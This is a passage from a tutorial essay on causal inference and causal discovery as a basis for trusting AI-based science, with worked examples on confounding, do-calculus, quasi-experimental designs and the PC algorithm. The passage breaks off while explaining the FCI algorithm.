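# Causal inference and causal discovery as a basis for trusting AI-based science

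## What AI-based science claims, and what makes a claim causal

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies how much one thing changes when someone changes another. Causal discovery is the related problem of working out, from data, which things affect which. Both are older than modern AI. In 1921 the geneticist Sewall Wright published a method for tracing effects along diagrams. In 1923 the statistician Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea of comparing the outcomes that different treatments would produce in the same subject, and in 1974 Donald Rubin turned it into a general framework for causal questions. The computer scientist Judea Pearl later developed a mathematical theory of causal diagrams.

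AI-based science is research in which an AI system proposes the claim, produces the data, runs the analysis or is itself being studied. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of system: assistants that help with one task under close direction, agentic systems that plan long computational workflows, self-driving laboratories that choose and run physical experiments, and "AI scientists" that carry out the whole process from hypothesis to experiment to revised belief. King does not count a system as a scientist merely because its predictions are useful.

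### Three kinds of claim

Some claims about the world are proposed by an AI system. Robin, built by the research organisation FutureHouse, is a set of agents (language models that use tools and take many steps towards a goal). Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, gave it the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers, proposed ten mechanisms and chose one, getting cells at the back of the eye to swallow more debris. It then suggested existing drugs that might do this. After two rounds of tests, the best candidate was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug. People did the laboratory work, as Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) explain in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, but Robin produced the hypotheses and the main analyses.

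In Robin's analysis, ripasudil raised the cells' uptake 7.5-fold over untreated controls. A human analysis found 1.75-fold. Both analyses show an increase, but the sizes differ greatly. Neither number is direct evidence about eyesight, since the cells were in a dish, taking up fluorescent beads. The developers say in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the published paper, that such treatments still need preclinical and clinical tests.

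Other claims are about the world but rest on data that an AI system produced. In *Chinese vs. World Bank Development Projects*, Daoud, Conlin and Jerzak (2025) studied whether development projects made African neighbourhoods richer between 2002 and 2013. Because nobody had surveyed the same neighbourhoods repeatedly over that period, they used a computer-vision model to estimate wealth from satellite images of 9,899 neighbourhoods in 36 countries. The model had been trained on images of places where household surveys were available. They estimate that Chinese and World Bank projects both raised wealth on average, and that the Chinese projects had larger and more consistent effects. People asked the question and designed the study, but if the model's wealth estimates are systematically wrong, the answer may be wrong too.

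A claim can also be about an AI system. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,152 invented case notes in matched pairs. The notes in each pair had identical clinical text and differed only in how they described the patient, such as by race, sex, age or income. They gave every note to ten configurations of language models. When the notes plainly described anorexia nervosa, the models almost always diagnosed it. When the notes were ambiguous, the diagnoses varied with the description of the patient. The odds of a diagnosis of major depression were about six times as high for a Black patient as for a White patient with the same symptoms.

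The kinds overlap, since Robin both proposed its claim and analysed the data behind it. Each example is about an effect, whether of a drug on cells, a project on wealth, or a label on a diagnosis. Causal questions like these arise when someone proposes to change something. Plenty of AI-based science is not about effects. For example, AlphaFold 2, a neural network, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, and a biologist can check a prediction by measuring the protein.

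### Why a good prediction can mislead about an action

A household barometer predicts storms well, but pushing its needle down does not cause a storm. Treating a predictor as a cause is an obvious mistake with a barometer, but it is much harder to spot when the variables are less familiar.

Suppose air pressure falls on 30 percent of days, the barometer needle falls only on those days, and a storm follows on 80 percent of them and on no others. Someone who reads the needle can forecast storms very well, because the chance of a storm is 80 percent when the needle is low and zero when it is high. But pushing the needle down every morning wouldn't change how often storms occur, which would still be on 24 percent of days (0.3 × 0.8).

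More data of the same sort would not help, because a record of needle readings and storms would look the same if the needle drove the weather. A machine-learning system trained on that record could reach the best possible accuracy and still give no grounds for choosing between the two explanations. *Causal Inference Makes Sense of AI*, in Communications of the ACM, gives a medical example in which a system may find that certain environmental conditions are associated with cancer without being able to determine which of them causes it.

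### Graphs, equations and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and with no loops. For the barometer it is

needle ← pressure → storm

A missing arrow in a causal graph is as much a claim as a drawn one. This graph has no arrow from the barometer needle to the storm, meaning that the needle has no direct effect on the storm.

A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, giving its value from its direct causes and random noise. Write A = 1 for a day of falling pressure, B = 1 for a low needle and S = 1 for a storm:

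- A = 1 with probability 0.3, otherwise 0
- B = A
- S = A × U, where U = 1 with probability 0.8, independently of A

In these equations, the right-hand side determines the left, as when a computer program assigns a value to a variable, so "B = A" means that pressure moves the needle and not the reverse. The noise term U stands for everything else that determines whether a low-pressure day turns stormy.

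An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, which Pearl writes as do(X = x). To work out its consequences, we replace the equation for X with X = x and leave every other equation unchanged. When we only observe a low needle, we keep all three equations and look at the days on which B = 1. These are the low-pressure days, so P(S = 1 | B = 1) = 0.8. When we push the needle to low, we replace B = A with B = 1. This does not affect the pressure, so P(S = 1 | do(B = 1)) = 0.24.

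Leaving the other equations unchanged is an assumption, and real actions often violate it. For example, someone given a pill also knows they are being treated, and that knowledge may have its own effects. Drug trials use placebos for this reason.

Neyman and Rubin's potential outcomes framework instead defines effects first for individual units. For each unit, Y(x) is the value the outcome would take if X were x. In the study by Daoud and colleagues, Y(1) is a neighbourhood's wealth if it gets a project and Y(0) is its wealth if it does not. The effect on that neighbourhood is Y(1) − Y(0), and the average effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the average over all neighbourhoods. One of the two values is always missing, because at any one time a neighbourhood either has the project or lacks it.

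The do-operator and potential outcomes describe the same thing. To find Y(x) in a structural causal model, we replace the equation for X with X = x, keep the unit's own noise terms, and solve for Y, so P(Y(x) = y) = P(Y = y | do(X = x)). With the barometer, S(0) and S(1) both equal A × U, so the needle has no effect on any day, and therefore none on average. People choose between the notations partly by discipline and partly for convenience. Potential outcomes are good for specifying the quantity a study aims to estimate, and graphs are good for showing its assumptions. Daoud and colleagues use both, for those two purposes.

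### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Most of the difficulty in causal inference comes from third variables. A confounder is a common cause of the supposed cause and the supposed effect:

project ← roads → wealth

Officials consult maps when they choose project sites. If they favour places with good roads, and good roads also make places richer, then neighbourhoods with projects will be richer even if the projects have no effect. Researchers can address this by comparing neighbourhoods with similar roads. Daoud and colleagues did not have the officials' maps, so they used satellite images taken before each project instead. Adding the images often shrank the estimated effects, as one would expect if the tabular data had missed some confounding. They acknowledge that political factors the images don't show may still confound the estimates.

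A mediator lies on the way from cause to effect. Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive and deadly scarring of the lungs. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes how its developers used AI both to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and to generate the molecule that blocks it. The intended graph is

rentosertib → TNIK activity → lung function

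Here, comparing like with like is misleading. The drug works by changing TNIK activity, so it would appear to do nothing in a comparison of patients with the same TNIK activity.

A collider is a common effect. Imagine a laboratory that takes a compound forward if it is cheap or potent:

cheap → taken forward ← potent

Suppose half of all compounds are cheap, half are potent, and the two properties are unrelated. If only compounds that are cheap, potent, or both go forward, then every expensive compound that goes forward is potent, but only half the cheap ones are. Anyone who studies only those compounds will find that cheap ones are less often potent than expensive ones, because of how the compounds were selected.

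A researcher should usually adjust for a confounder, but should not adjust for a collider, or for a mediator when estimating the total effect. The data do not always show which of these a variable is. C is a confounder in X ← C → Y and a mediator in X → C → Y, but both graphs imply that X and Y are unrelated once C is held fixed, so no statistical test on those three variables alone can tell the graphs apart. The researcher needs other information, such as whether X or C came first.

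### What random assignment removes

Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* gives the company's account of a randomised trial of rentosertib. The investigators randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what.

About half of the patients were also taking one of the standard drugs for the disease. In ordinary practice, this could bias the comparison, because doctors might prefer to try a new drug on patients for whom the standard ones had failed, and those patients might have been declining faster anyway. Random assignment deletes the arrow from such factors to treatment. Chance decides who gets rentosertib, so nothing about the patient can influence it, including earlier treatment, severity and things that nobody thought to measure. These factors still affect the lungs, but they are no longer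 common causes of treatment and outcome. Within the trial, P(Y | X = x) therefore equals P(Y | do(X = x)). In the language of potential outcomes, the assignment is independent of Y(0) and Y(1), so the average outcome among the treated estimates what the average would have been had everyone taken the drug.

The equality holds for probabilities, which a small trial can estimate only roughly. The 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day gained 98.4 mL of forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can blow out after a full breath, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 10.9 to 185.9. The 17 on placebo lost 20.3 mL, with an interval from −116.1 to 75.6. The difference is about 119 mL. Combining the two margins of error in the usual way for independent groups gives it a margin of roughly 130 mL, so these figures alone do not rule out that the drug has no effect. In September, Insilico Medicine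 (2026) announced the first patient in a larger Phase III trial.

Randomisation also protects only the comparison that the investigators randomised. Insilico Medicine reports that patients whose blood levels of COL1A1, a protein linked to scarring, fell the most tended to gain the most lung capacity, and takes this as a sign of the drug's anti-scarring action. That may well be right, but nobody assigned COL1A1 levels at random, and a patient who was improving for some other reason could show both changes.

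### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorts questions into three levels, and rentosertib can illustrate all of them.

Association concerns which variables occur together, such as whether patients who happen to be taking rentosertib have better lung function than patients who are not. Records are enough to answer this question, and the quantity is P(Y | X = x).

Intervention concerns the effect of an action, such as how much lung function would change, on average, if doctors gave rentosertib to every patient with the disease. Answering this requires P(Y | do(X = x)), which a trial can estimate, at least for patients like those who took part. Researchers can estimate it from records only with assumptions strong enough to turn the question into one about associations, a step called identification.

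Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened to a particular person under different circumstances. For example, if a patient took rentosertib and her breathing improved, would it have improved without the drug? Even a perfect trial doesn't settle this. Suppose 60 percent of patients improve on a drug and 40 percent improve on placebo. The drug might help 20 percent and harm nobody, or it might help 60 percent and keep the other 40 percent from recovering as they would have on placebo. The trial results would be the same in both cases, but the risk to patients would be very different. Telling the two cases apart requires assumptions about the mechanism, such as those expressed in the equations of a structural causal model.

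AI systems are an unusual exception, as McCalla and colleagues observe, because anyone can give a language model the same patient note with one description changed, whereas nobody can rerun a human patient's diagnosis with a different race. However, a counterfactual holds the noise fixed, and language models normally choose their words partly at random, so two runs may differ by chance. Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, minimized that randomness in a similar test on 705 dental X-rays. They found that, for some models, including the fields for race and sex but filling them in as "Not stated" changed the answers compared with leaving the fields out. The measured effect of a label can therefore depend on which of these two unlabeled versions it is compared with. A change in the output also does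 not show why the model responded to the label.

Several authors now propose causal methods as the basis for trusting AI, in science and elsewhere. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that causal grounding is necessary for genuine intelligence, and that the most consequential failures of modern AI are causal failures with known statistical remedies. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) proposes judging models by their accuracy under interventions as well as on passive observations. Both papers are about AI in general. King, writing about science, lists causal reasoning among the abilities that an AI scientist must combine. Pearl is more modest in the Communications of the ACM article, where he describes the methods as tools for deciding "what additional assumptions are needed" before a given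 type of data can support a causal claim.

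## Turning an AI system's finding into a causal question the data can answer

Suppose an AI system searches a hospital's records and reports that a drug harms recovery. The records cover 1,000 patients, half of whom took the drug (the figures are invented):

| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 90 of 100 recovered (90%) | 320 of 400 recovered (80%) |
| Severe cases | 200 of 400 recovered (50%) | 40 of 100 recovered (40%) |
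| All patients | 290 of 500 recovered (58%) | 360 of 500 recovered (72%) |

In the bottom row, the drug looks 14 points worse than no drug, which supports the AI system's finding. But when mild and severe cases are compared separately, the drug looks 10 points better in each group. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It can happen here because most of the patients who took the drug were severe cases and most of the others were mild.

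### Naming the quantity and the trial

The claim "the drug harms recovery" does not specify who is harmed, compared with what, or by when. To turn it into a question that data could answer, a researcher defines the treatment (starting the drug on the day of admission versus not starting it that day), the outcome (recovery within 30 days) and the population (adults admitted with the disease). The researcher then chooses an estimand, the exact quantity to estimate, before analysing any data.

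One possible estimand is the average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], which is the recovery rate if every patient took the drug minus the rate if none did. Another is the average effect on the patients who took it, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = 1]. If the drug did nothing in mild cases and raised the recovery rate by 20 percentage points in severe ones, the average effect would be 10 points, because half of all patients have severe cases, but the effect on those who took it would be 16 points, because four fifths of them do. A hospital deciding whether to give the drug to everyone needs the first number, and one deciding whether to withdraw it from its present users needs the second.

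It also helps to write down the randomised trial one would run if one could, known as the target trial, and then to match each part of it to the records. Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, in *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*, a guideline that the medical journal JAMA published in September 2025, list the parts of such a protocol. For the hospital, it might look like this:

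| Part of the protocol | The trial one would run | Its counterpart in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults admitted with the disease who have never taken the drug | Diagnosis codes and past prescriptions |
| Treatment strategies | Start the drug on the day of admission, or do not | A prescription on that day, or none |
| Assignment | Random | The doctor's choice, with adjustment for whatever influenced it |
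| Follow-up | From assignment to day 30 | From the day of admission to day 30 |
| Outcome | Recovery by day 30 | Discharge notes and later visits |
| Causal contrast | Difference in recovery between the assigned groups | The same difference |
| Identifying assumptions | Patients who drop out resemble those who stay | The same, and no unmeasured confounding |
| Analysis plan | Compare recovery rates | Compare them after adjustment |

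The follow-up row helps prevent an error that is easy to make with records. For example, doctors might usually start the drug on the third day, and the AI system might count as "treated" anyone who ever received it. Patients who got better on the second day and went home without the drug would then count as untreated recoveries, making a useless drug look harmful. Starting follow-up for both groups at assignment removes this bias. As Cashin and colleagues explain, investigators can then concentrate on the limits of the data themselves, such as confounding, measurement error and missing records.

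### One table, two graphs

Suppose first that "severity" is how ill the patient was on admission, and that doctors tended to give the drug to the sickest. Severity is then a confounder:

drug ← severity → recovery, and drug → recovery

The back-door criterion is a test for whether adjusting for a set of variables Z is enough to remove confounding. Z passes if it meets two conditions:

1. No variable in Z is an effect of the treatment, direct or indirect.
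2. Z blocks every path between treatment and outcome that has an arrow pointing into the treatment.

Adjusting for a variable on a path blocks the path, unless the variable is a collider there. A collider blocks the path when left alone, and adjusting for it, or for one of its effects, can open the path. If Z passes, the adjustment formula gives the effect:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

In the first graph, severity passes. Half of all patients have mild cases and half have severe ones, so the recovery rate would be 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70 percent if everyone took the drug and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 60 percent if nobody did. The drug raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points, so the AI system's claim is wrong. The pooled figure of 58 percent comes from the same recovery rates with different weights, 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8, because only a fifth of those who took the drug had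 mild cases. The formula requires both treated and untreated patients at each level of severity, or one of the rates would be missing.

Now suppose that "severity" is the worst state the patient reached during the stay, and that the drug itself can make the illness worse:

drug → severity → recovery, and drug → recovery

Severity now fails the first condition, and adjusting for it would hide part of what the drug does. If nothing else influences both who gets the drug and who recovers, there is no path to block. The pooled difference is then the total effect, a harm of 14 points, and the AI system is right. On this reading, the drug raises the share of severe cases from 20 to 80 percent, which outweighs whatever good it does at a given severity.

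In *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, Pearl (2013) draws the same two graphs, with gender as the third variable in one and blood pressure in the other. As with the simpler graphs for a confounder and a mediator, no statistical test on the three variables can show which of the two is right, so someone has to find out what the hospital meant by "severity" and when staff recorded it.

Timing alone does not always settle the matter, however. Pearl also gives a graph in which the third variable can come before the treatment and the researcher should still leave it alone. In hospital terms, it might be:

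drug ← insurance → blood test ← frailty → recovery

Here good insurance makes patients more likely to get both the drug and a blood test on admission, and frail patients also get the test more often. The test is therefore a collider, a shared effect of insurance and frailty, and adjusting for it would introduce bias. An analyst who adjusts for everything recorded before treatment, as an automated system easily might, would make this mistake. Pearl adds that adjusting for further variables can reverse an association repeatedly. Students who smoke might get higher grades than nonsmokers overall, lower grades than nonsmokers of the same age, and higher grades than nonsmokers of the same age and parental income. A system that tries many sets of adjustments could therefore find support for either answer.

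### What do-calculus adds

Identification means showing that the estimand can be computed from the kind of data available if stated assumptions hold. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines an effect as identifiable from a graph if any two models that share the graph and give the same probabilities for the observed variables also give the same P(y | do(x)).

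The back-door criterion is one way to establish this, but some effects are identifiable even though no set of variables passes it. Do-calculus, which Pearl published in 1995, covers these cases too. It consists of three rules for rewriting an expression. Each applies if every path between Y and Z is blocked, given X and W, in a copy of the graph with certain arrows removed:

- **Ignore an observation:** P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w). Remove the arrows into X.
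- **Treat an intervention as an observation:** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w). Remove the arrows into X and out of Z.
- **Ignore an intervention:** P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w). Remove the arrows into X, and then those into any member of Z that is not a cause, direct or indirect, of W.

The aim is an expression with no "do" in it, because we can estimate such an expression from ordinary records. For the first hospital graph, we first split the effect by severity: P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)). The drug doesn't affect severity on admission, so the third rule lets us replace P(z | do(x)) with P(z). Among patients of equal severity, no confounding remains, so the second rule lets us replace P(y | do(x), z) with P(y | x, z). These two substitutions give the adjustment formula.

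The rules can also deal with some confounders that nobody measured. Suppose that frailty influences both prescribing and recovery but is missing from the records. Suppose also that the drug works only by lowering a marker of inflammation, and that frailty has no effect on the marker except through the drug:

drug ← frailty → recovery, and drug → marker → recovery

No recorded variable passes the back-door criterion for the drug and recovery. But the effect of the drug on the marker is unconfounded, and adjusting for the drug removes the confounding between the marker and recovery. Do-calculus joins these two effects into what is known as the front-door formula, where m is the level of the marker and x′ runs over both treatment groups:

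P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

The rules are also complete, meaning that if an effect is identifiable from the graph and the data, its formula can be derived by applying some sequence of them. If no sequence works, the researcher needs different data or stronger assumptions, because a better analysis of the same data will not help.

The hospital would be in that position if frailty were unmeasured and there were no such marker. The records show how 500 patients fared on the drug, but not how the other 500 would have fared on it. If all 1,000 had taken it, between 29 and 79 percent might have recovered. By the same reasoning, the recovery rate with no drug could be between 36 and 86 percent. The drug's effect therefore lies between a 57-point drop in the recovery rate and a 43-point rise. Records from a million more patients would make the ends of that range more precise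 but would not narrow it.

### Three designs for unmeasured confounding

Researchers who can't measure every confounder often look for a situation in which something other than the patient's prospects determined the treatment. The three most common designs that use such situations are instrumental variables, regression discontinuity and difference-in-differences. Choosing a design is easier than specifying it properly. In *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026), a language model named the right strategy for 81 percent of 174 causal questions but got the full specification right for only 38 percent.

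An instrumental variable is something that changes who gets the treatment and has no other connection with the outcome. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) uses the example of a letter about influenza vaccination sent to physicians. Writing V for the instrument, the estimate is

effect = Cov(Y, V) / Cov(X, V)

When a letter is either sent or not, the estimated effect of treatment is the letter's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on treatment. If letters about the hospital's drug raised its use from 40 to 60 percent and recovery from 64 to 66 percent, the drug's estimated effect on recovery would be 2/20, or 10 percentage points. This is the average effect among patients who take the drug only because of the letter, and it assumes that the letter doesn't discourage anyone from taking the drug.

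The letter must also be unrelated to patients' prospects, which sending letters at random would ensure. The most disputed assumption, the exclusion restriction, is that the letter affects recovery only through the drug. A physician who reads the letter might also take other steps for the patient, which randomising the letters would not prevent.

Researchers can check directly that the letter changes treatment. Together, the other assumptions imply a set of inequalities, which *Instrument Validity for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (2020) sets out. The share of patients who both take the drug and recover must be at least as high with the letter as without it, and so must the share who take it and don't recover. The two corresponding shares for patients who don't take the drug must be at least as high without the letter as with it. If the data violate any of these inequalities, the instrument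 is invalid. But *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) warns against treating data that satisfy them as evidence that the instrument is valid, even when the dataset is large.

Regression discontinuity uses a threshold. If doctors give the drug to every patient whose severity score reaches 50 and to nobody below, then patients who score 49 and 50 are nearly alike except for the drug. Writing R for the score and c for the threshold, the effect is the jump in recovery at that point:

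effect at c = lim(r↓c) E[Y | R = r] − lim(r↑c) E[Y | R = r]

The key assumption is continuity, meaning that average recovery would not jump at a score of 50 if treatment did not change there. *Testing Continuity of a Density via g-order statistics* (2018) calls this "fundamentally untestable", but describes two consequences of a stronger assumption that researchers do test: neither patients' earlier characteristics nor the number of patients jumps at the threshold. If doctors rounded 49 up to 50 for patients they wanted to treat, the density test in *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) could reveal a pile-up just above the threshold. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) adds a check on placebo outcomes, which the treatment cannot affect. The design could pass these checks and still fail if, for example, a score of 50 also sent patients to intensive care.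 Even when it succeeds, it gives the effect only for patients near the threshold.

Difference-in-differences compares changes over time. Suppose one hospital adopts the drug and its recovery rate goes from 60 to 72 percent, while at a second hospital, which does not adopt it, the rate goes from 58 to 65. The estimate is (72 − 60) − (65 − 58) = 5 points. In general, with G = 1 for the group that adopts the treatment,

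effect = (E[Y_after | G = 1] − E[Y_before | G = 1]) − (E[Y_after | G = 0] − E[Y_before | G = 0])

This is the average effect on the group that adopted the treatment. Any constant difference between the hospitals cancels out. The design requires parallel trends, meaning that without the drug the first hospital's rate would also have risen by 7 points. Nobody can observe that, so researchers usually check whether the two hospitals' rates moved in parallel before the drug arrived.

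Checking for parallel trends before a treatment is weaker evidence than it looks. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences* (2022) points out that trends can be parallel beforehand and diverge afterwards, and that the test often lacks the power to detect an existing divergence. It adds that when chance hides a divergence and lets a study pass, the same chance can distort the estimated effect. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) reports simulated studies of a treatment that had no effect, in which the groups drifted apart by a tenth of a standard deviation per period. Only 5 percent should have found an effect, but about 72 percent of all the studies did, as did 25 percent of those that passed the test.

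*Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists requirements besides parallel trends, including that nobody changes their behaviour in anticipation of the policy, that its effects do not spill over into the comparison group, and that no other policy starts at the same time. For each requirement, the paper specifies the evidence that a credible study would report. When an assumption can't be tested, researchers can still use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how badly it would have to fail to overturn the result.

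### The causal hierarchy theorem

The data cannot establish the key assumption in any of these designs. A theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues shows why some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. In one of their examples, half the patients on record took a treatment, and half of the treated and half of the untreated recovered. Two different models predict exactly these records. In one, the treatment does nothing for anyone. In the other, every untreated patient who failed to recover would have recovered with the treatment, so giving it to everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50 to 75 percent.

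The causal hierarchy theorem generalises this to Pearl's three levels of association, intervention and counterfactuals, and states that the levels almost always stay distinct. A higher level would "collapse" to a lower one if every structural causal model that agreed with the one that generated the data about everything at the lower level also agreed with it about everything at the higher level. If intervention collapsed to association, observational data could answer every question about the effects of actions.

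"Almost always" here means that the models in which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero. A model drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution over the possible models has zero probability of having a collapse, although such models do exist. For example, if X is a coin flip and Y copies X, experiments settle every counterfactual question about the two.

For every real model, there is a rival model that gives the same observational data but different results under some intervention. If the variables in the real model affect one another, the rival can have a hidden common cause that sets them all, with none affecting any other. If they do not affect one another, the rival can contain an effect that does not show in the data, as in the treatment example.

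The theorem holds however much data we have, because it already assumes exact knowledge of every probability at the lower level. A better predictor doesn't help either, because it estimates P(y | x) more accurately, and P(y | x) is the same in all the rival models. According to *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021), even when a generative neural network can fit any data distribution, fitting it to observational data does not enable it to produce samples of what would happen under an intervention. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) proves a version of the theorem for models that merge detailed variables into broader ones, so simplifying the variables does not avoid the problem.

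A language model can often answer questions about interventions correctly. This is consistent with the rule above, because its training text includes descriptions of experiments and mechanisms, which is knowledge from the higher levels. If the model concludes that the hospital's drug is harmful, that conclusion may rest partly on such knowledge, and a reader needs to know what the knowledge was to check the conclusion.

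Bareinboim and colleagues stress that causal inference is still possible under the theorem. If the graph is right and every common cause in it is measured, the effect of any intervention that the data cover can be computed from observational data. The theorem means that the knowledge in the graph has to come from a source other than those data.

Experiments supply some of that knowledge, but even a perfect trial usually cannot show how many patients recovered because of the drug. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove that any assumption strong enough to answer all counterfactual questions from observational and experimental data is impossible to verify statistically, even with infinitely many ideal experiments. This holds even when the order in which the variables occur is known.

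## Recovering a causal graph from data

The hospital could ask its staff what "severity" meant. A psychologist with answers to 50 questions, or a biologist with measurements of thousands of genes, often has nobody to ask, because nobody knows which variables affect which. Causal discovery is meant for such cases. Its methods still need assumptions, because the causal hierarchy theorem applies here too, but these are mostly general assumptions about how causes show up in data rather than knowledge of the particular variables.

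The oldest methods look for independencies in the data. Two variables are independent if knowing one does not help to predict the other. They are independent given a third variable if knowing one does not help to predict the other among cases that have the same value of the third. Different graphs can imply different independencies, so the independencies found in the data rule out many graphs.

### Three assumptions

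Under the causal Markov condition, each variable is independent of everything it does not affect, given its direct causes. If stress affects sleep only through anxiety, and nothing else connects them, then among equally anxious people stress does not help predict sleep.

The Markov condition can hold for a variable but fail for a coarser record of it. Suppose stress affects sleep only through anxiety, and a clinic records anxiety only as mild, moderate or severe. Among patients marked "moderate", the more stressed ones will tend to be nearer the severe end and to sleep worse, so stress will still predict sleep. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* that this always happens in such a chain when the three variables are related and jointly follow a normal distribution.

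Faithfulness is the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and not from effects that happen to cancel. Suppose exercise (X) increases appetite (M), appetite increases weight (Y), and exercise also reduces weight directly:

- M = 0.5X + noise
- Y = 0.8M − 0.4X + noise

Exercise has an effect of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 on weight through appetite and a direct effect of −0.4. These cancel exactly, so exercise and weight look unrelated even though exercise affects weight.

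Exact cancellation is very unlikely unless a regulating mechanism, such as a thermostat, produces it. But near cancellation causes similar problems. If the direct effect were −0.38 and each variable had a variance of 1, the correlation between exercise and weight would be 0.02. A standard test would need about 20,000 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. *Algebraic Statistics in Practice* (2019) explains that reliable results from finite samples require a stronger form of faithfulness, which also excludes near cancellations and can be very restrictive with many variables.

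Causal sufficiency means that the data include every common cause of two or more measured variables. The hospital's data would violate it if frailty affected both who received the drug and who recovered, but was not measured. An algorithm that assumed sufficiency would then connect the drug and recovery in its graph even if the drug did nothing.

### Running the PC algorithm by hand

Under the three assumptions, two variables have an arrow between them if and only if no set of the other variables makes them independent. The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, relies on this result.

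Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, illustrate the algorithm with a graph of four variables:

X → Z ← Y, and Z → W

For example, X might be fertiliser, Y rainfall, Z a crop's growth and W the harvest. The algorithm receives only the data. It starts by joining every pair of variables, which gives six edges without directions. It then tests each pair for independence, first with nothing held fixed, then with one other variable held fixed, then with two. If the tests give the right answers, three edges go:

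| Edge | Result of the tests | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| X — Y | Independent with nothing held fixed | Remove |
| X — W | Dependent at first, but independent given Z | Remove |
| Y — W | Dependent at first, but independent given Z | Remove |
| X — Z | Dependent in every test | Keep |
| Y — Z | Dependent in every test | Keep |
| Z — W | Dependent in every test | Keep |

To limit the number of independence tests, the PC algorithm holds fixed only variables that still share an edge with one of the two variables being tested. According to *A review of some recent advances in causal inference* (2015), this makes the algorithm feasible for thousands of variables if the graph has few edges.

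The algorithm next works out the directions of the arrows. X and Y are both joined to Z but not to each other, and they were independent without holding Z fixed. If Z were a common cause of X and Y, or lay on a chain between them, X and Y would have been dependent until Z was held fixed. So Z must be a collider, and the algorithm draws X → Z ← Y.

Only the edge between Z and W still has no direction. If it pointed from W to Z, then Z would also be a collider between X and W, and X and W would have been independent with nothing held fixed. They were not, so the algorithm draws Z → W and has now recovered the whole graph.

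When faithfulness fails, the same steps produce a wrong graph. In the exercise example, PC finds that exercise and weight are independent and removes the edge between them. Because it found this independence without holding appetite fixed, it treats appetite as a collider and draws exercise → appetite ← weight. This graph lacks the edge between exercise and weight and reverses the arrow from appetite to weight.

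### When several graphs fit equally well

Now suppose the true graph is the chain X → Z → Y. The only independence in the data is between X and Y given Z. PC removes the edge between X and Y and establishes that Z is not a collider, which leaves three possibilities:

- X → Z → Y
- X ← Z ← Y
- X ← Z → Y

These graphs are Markov equivalent, meaning they imply the same independencies. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not joined. PC cannot distinguish equivalent graphs, however much data it has, so it returns X — Z — Y.

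The choice of graph can greatly change the estimated effect of X on Y. Suppose the relations are linear, each variable has a variance of 1, and the correlations are 0.5 between X and Z and 0.6 between Z and Y. Raising X by one unit would raise Y by 0.3 in the first graph and would not change Y in the other two. One way to use PC's output is to estimate the effect in every graph of the class. Glymour and colleagues describe a study that did this for the effects of 21,326 genes on when a plant flowers, and used the smallest estimate for each gene in its ranking. In the example above, the smallest estimate of the effect of X on Y is zero.

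Outside knowledge can determine which way the edges point. If X came first, the first edge must point from X to Z, and the second must then point from Z to Y, because Z is not a collider. *A practical guide to causal discovery with cohort data* (2021) describes how researchers can give the PC algorithm such an ordering before running it.

*Causal Discovery and Prediction* (2023) explains that an arrow in PC's output means every graph in the class contains that arrow. An undirected edge means one variable directly affects the other, but the class includes graphs with either direction. It does not mean that the variables affect each other. A missing edge means neither variable directly affects the other. All three readings depend on whether the assumptions and the test results are correct. The graph doesn't give effect sizes, and it normally comes without a measure of confidence in each edge.

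### Allowing for hidden common causes

FCI, short for Fast Causal Inference, is a version of PC that does not assume causal sufficiency. Glymour and colleagues show how it can detect a hidden common cause. Suppose the true graph is

X → Y ← U → Z ← W

and nobody has measured U. The tests leave three edges: X — Y, Y — Z and Z — W. X and Z are independent with nothing held fixed, so Y is a collider between them, and the edge from Z must have an arrowhead at Y. In the same way, Y and W are independent, so the edge from Y must have an arrowhead at Z.

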